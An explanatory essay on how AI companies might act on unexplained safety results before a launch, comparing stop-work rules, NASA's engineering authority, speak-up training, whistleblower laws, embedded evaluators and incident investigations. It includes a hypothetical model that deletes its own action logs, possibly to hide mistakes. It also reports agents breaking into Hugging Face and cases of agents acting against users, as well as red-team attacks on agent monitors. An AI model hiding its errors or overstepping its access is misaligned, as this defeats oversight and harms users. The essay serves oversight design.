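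A hypothetical case helps compare the remedies. A company plans to launch an office assistant on Thursday. On Monday, a tester finds that the model deleted part of its action log in 3 of 400 trial runs. Her test software may have a bug, or the model may be hiding its mistakes. She would need about a week to find out by herself, and no test score has crossed a limit that would stop the launch.

### Cords and stop-work rules

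On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which turns on a light, and a team leader walks over to help. The line stops only if they haven't fixed the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that worker's section. In Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard case study of Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, only about one pull in twelve stopped the line. Pulling the cord is therefore mostly a way to ask for help, which is much easier than asking for a stoppage.

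Giving workers a cord to pull does little by itself. BBC News reported in 2007 that workers at Georgetown pulled theirs about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs only twice a week. The article attributed the difference to decades of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. This is one journalist's comparison of two plants, but a difference in the number of faults could hardly explain a thousandfold gap.

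Oil companies commonly give every worker the authority to stop a job that looks unsafe. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had this authority on April 20, 2010, when they tested whether cement had sealed a well in the Gulf of Mexico. The pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. Somebody offered an explanation for the rise, and the crew repeated the test on a different pipe, got the reading they wanted and continued working. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people.

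According to the presidential commission on the spill, the well was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. In a survey a few weeks earlier, 46% of the crew members who took part thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But fear may have had little to do with the pressure test, because the crew seem to have believed the explanation, and people don't use stop authority when they think nothing is wrong.

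People often don't step in when they see a danger. The RAD Group, a consultancy, surveyed more than 2,600 workers and reported in 2011 that they had stepped in on only about two in five of the unsafe acts they saw. A common reason was that the other person might get angry or defensive. The figure is rough because it relies on memory and comes from a company that sells training on this subject.

Hospitals provide a much better test. Ken Hillman and colleagues (2005) randomly chose 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce an emergency team that any staff member could call if a patient met set criteria, such as an abnormal pulse, or simply worried them. Those hospitals had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, against 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was about the same (5.3 per 1,000 against 5.9, a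 difference that could easily be chance). Even with permission and a clear rule, staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

A Toyota-style rule would work better for the tester with the deleted logs than a bare right to stop the launch. Under this rule, she calls for help on Monday, and an engineer from outside the launch team has to join her within the hour. If they can't explain the result by Wednesday noon, the launch is automatically postponed. The engineer could settle the matter quickly by repeating the 400 runs overnight with separate test software. If the model deletes its logs in 0.75% of runs, the chance of seeing no deletions is about 5% (0.9925^400), so a clean result would point to a bug in the first setup.

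The company could also count the calls for help during each launch. Unexplained results are normal in this work, so if nobody asked for help, some testers probably didn't feel able to.

### An engineering authority outside the schedule

The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority for the shuttle, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only the authority could grant exceptions to technical requirements. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. The power to define anomalies mattered because the shuttle program had come to treat falling foam as a maintenance problem, which did not require permission to fly.

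NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority, and he delegated the power to named specialists. In 2006, under a new administrator, the agency reorganized the system around the engineering departments of its centers. Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT simulated the original system in 2005 and found that such an authority could lose influence over time. If managers stop taking its advice seriously, good engineers avoid working for it, which gives managers even less reason to listen. The simulation doesn't show that this actually happened at NASA.

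The authority was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because they thought foam on part of its fuel tank might break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing in part that a delay would create worse schedule pressure later, when NASA had to finish the space station before retiring the shuttle. The two officials did not appeal, because the crew could have waited at the station for rescue if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on July 4 and came home safely.

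One safe flight can't show whether Griffin was right, but NASA's way of deciding had improved since Challenger. Griffin heard the objections to this launch, overruled them openly and took responsibility, whereas the officials with the final say on the Challenger launch had never heard about the engineers' objections.

At the AI company, someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the Thursday launch would decide whether three deleted logs are an anomaly. If she decides they are, the chief executive can still launch, but only by signing an exception that identifies the unexplained result. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less authority, because the company's leadership can decide without waiting for it. Even an independent authority can't act on a result that a tester doesn't report.

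### Training people to speak up

In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. Ten people died. The other crew members knew the fuel was low but didn't warn the captain forcefully enough. Airlines later developed crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, question the captain and listen to junior colleagues.

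Pilots like the training, and it changes how they act in exercises. Paul O'Connor and colleagues (2008) combined 16 studies and found that the training had large effects on attitudes and behavior and a medium effect on knowledge. Accidents are so rare that studies of this size can't show whether the training prevents them. The long fall in crashes doesn't establish this either, because airlines also improved aircraft, navigation and air traffic control over the same decades.

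Doctors have adopted a similar technique called the two-challenge rule. A junior doctor with a concern raises it, raises it again if she gets no proper answer, and then goes to somebody else. May Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught the rule to 40 anesthesia trainees between two simulated operations. In the second, the trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively. But the study had no comparison group, and the trainees had just discussed speaking up, so they would have known what the second simulation was about.

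A later experiment by some of the same researchers did have a comparison group. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practicing anesthesiologists to a simulated case either before or after a workshop on speaking up. Those who had already attended the workshop spoke up no more than those who hadn't. The doctors said they were held back by uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience, and the reaction they expected. A workshop can't do much about uncertainty over the problem itself, which is also the tester's main difficulty on Monday.

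Results for patients are mixed too. Peter Nielsen and colleagues (2007) ran a randomized trial of teamwork training in the maternity units of 15 American hospitals, covering more than 28,000 deliveries. The rate of bad outcomes fell from 9.0% to 8.3% in the trained hospitals and from 9.4% to 7.2% in the untrained ones, so the training had no detectable effect on that rate. But trained teams started emergency cesareans faster, after an average of 21 minutes rather than 33.

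The most encouraging result comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, where Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) found that deaths after surgery fell by 18% at 74 hospitals that had adopted a team training program and by 7% at 34 that had not yet done so. The researchers hadn't assigned hospitals at random. The program also included briefings, checklists and a year of follow-up coaching, and it may have seemed to do more than a workshop because these changed daily work as well as people's willingness to talk.

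With training, the tester might tell the release manager, "The model deleted its own logs in three runs, I can't explain it, and I need a week." If he dismisses her concern, she repeats it and then goes to the head of safety. Many employees believe they need solid data or a solution before they raise a concern, and a script like this makes it normal to speak up without either. But a manager who has no power to delay the launch can only sympathize, so the company should also train the people above him.

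### Laws that protect reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Contractors and most other engineers aren't covered, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct.

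The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists the kinds of incident that count, which include help with a biological weapon and a model escaping its developer's control.

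The law covers the tester because of her job, but three deleted logs probably don't amount to a specific and substantial danger. She may have a stronger case if she reports a violation of the law itself, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If her company's framework says that staff must explain any tampering with logs before a release, launching on Thursday without that explanation would be a violation. The law therefore protects more of employees' concerns when a company's published rules are precise, which could give companies a reason to write vague ones.

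European Union law protects more people. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report directly to the authorities and, in limited circumstances such as an imminent danger to the public, to the press. But they too must be reporting a breach of the law, and an unexplained result isn't one by itself.

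Large developers in California must run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Under the European directive, a company has seven days to acknowledge a report and up to three months to give feedback. Both systems can be too slow for a three-day deadline, since customers could have been using the model for weeks before the tester heard anything.

There is little record so far of how these reporting channels are used. The European Commission opened an anonymous reporting tool for AI in November 2025, and California's attorney general must publish yearly summaries starting in January 2027. Neither appears to have released figures yet.

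Experience with corporate fraud suggests that legal protection alone won't bring many people forward. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed about one in six. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. In health care, where the law can give a whistleblower part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. SB 53 lets employees who win in court recover legal fees, but it offers no such reward.

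Aviation has a channel for reporting minor safety concerns. American pilots, mechanics and controllers send roughly 100,000 reports a year to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it to NASA within ten days. They don't have to show that a disaster was close. A similar body for AI could compare the tester's three deleted logs with odd results from other companies, although this would help future launches more than hers.

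### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company know about Anthropic's systems. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six people from METR received company laptops, desks and internal tools, and that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

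In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access." In November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower agreements with four organizations. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's arrangement to contract work.

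The other two have published their terms in more detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

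| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, roughly like Anthropic's own risk staff | Its assessments, and its opinion of any redactions | Redaction in narrow categories set beforehand; no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, including what it couldn't assess | Redaction of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavorable |
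| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | A report on released models only | Approval of Transluce's staff, any further access, and redaction of non-public information |

Redaction can keep important evidence from readers even when a company has no veto. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. It could redact anything non-public from this assessment, although three weeks earlier it had announced that redactions would be limited to narrow categories. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how much was missing, so readers know that they are largely taking METR's word for those conclusions.

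METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. But the review came out in November, almost four months after the date it assessed.

Critics doubt that an evaluator in this position can be independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged the social ties. Its disagreement over the threshold suggests that these ties don't prevent it from dissenting, although nobody can know what an evaluator with weaker ties would have written.

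It can matter a lot who chooses and pays an inspector. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some plants, chosen at random. These auditors were paid from a central fund and subject to random rechecks. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limits, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so it's unclear from the experiment which one mattered most.

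AI companies still choose their evaluators. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one of the problems in Gujarat, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full, unredacted report.

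Auditors also need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that accountants verify standardized claims, whereas AI companies rarely make claims about loss of control that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. She would rather have companies publish the evidence than have the public rely on an evaluator's private judgment. METR's redacted report shows why publishing it is difficult, since the most useful evidence may also be the most valuable to competitors.

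There is some direct evidence that outside evaluators find weaknesses. In 2026, METR reported on two three-week exercises that each turned up new ones. In the first, one of its staff attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. The second, at OpenAI, also involved a colleague from Redwood Research. The companies' own engineers might have found as many weaknesses if given three uninterrupted weeks, but an outsider with no part in the launch is more likely to get that time.

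### What an evaluator could do by Thursday

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving evaluators the same access as employees. This would help the tester because such an evaluator would already have a desk, a login and some knowledge of the model on Monday. An outside group that had to negotiate access first would probably miss the launch.

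Whether she can talk to that evaluator depends on the evaluator's agreement with the company. Under the terms METR has at Anthropic, she could walk over and show the evaluator the transcripts. At OpenAI, she might not be on the list of employees approved to speak to Apollo Research. In that case, Apollo would have to involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That is reasonable for planned interviews but a poor channel for someone nervous about her manager.

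Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, which it could do by rerunning the test if it had access to the right model. But the public might still not hear about the problem before the launch, because OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix the problems they find before they publish, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

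These companies have announced only that outside evaluators can inspect, ask questions and publish findings. An evaluator who shares the tester's worry would therefore have to persuade someone inside the company to delay the launch, though an executive may find it harder to dismiss a concern that could appear in a public report.

### Independent investigation after an incident

Suppose nobody delays the launch, and two months later the assistant deletes a customer's records and hides it. The company will want to know why, but it will also have reasons not to investigate too closely what its staff knew on that Monday.

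In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigation of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Investigators would ask which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, whether specific training had rewarded the behavior, and whether the company's planned fix addresses the cause.

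METR says that to answer such questions, investigators need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. Some might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behavior disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

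The investigation that OpenAI allowed was much smaller. METR and Redwood Research could examine only one week of the incident, and they couldn't run the prototype that did most of the damage because OpenAI had shut it down and locked it away. The original plan gave them two days on site, although OpenAI later invited them back twice for more data and experiments.

In the United States, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, and neither the airline nor the manufacturer decides how long an investigation may take or which weeks it may examine. The board cannot ground an aircraft, but it publishes its findings and recommendations, and it can criticize the regulator too.

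In the office assistant case, similarly independent investigators could interview the tester, find her three transcripts and establish who had seen them before Thursday. They could also run the model to learn whether the deleted logs and the customer's lost records had the same cause. The inquiry would come too late for that customer, but a manager who expects one has a reason to write down on Monday why he thinks the result is harmless. When he tries, he may discover that he can't explain why.
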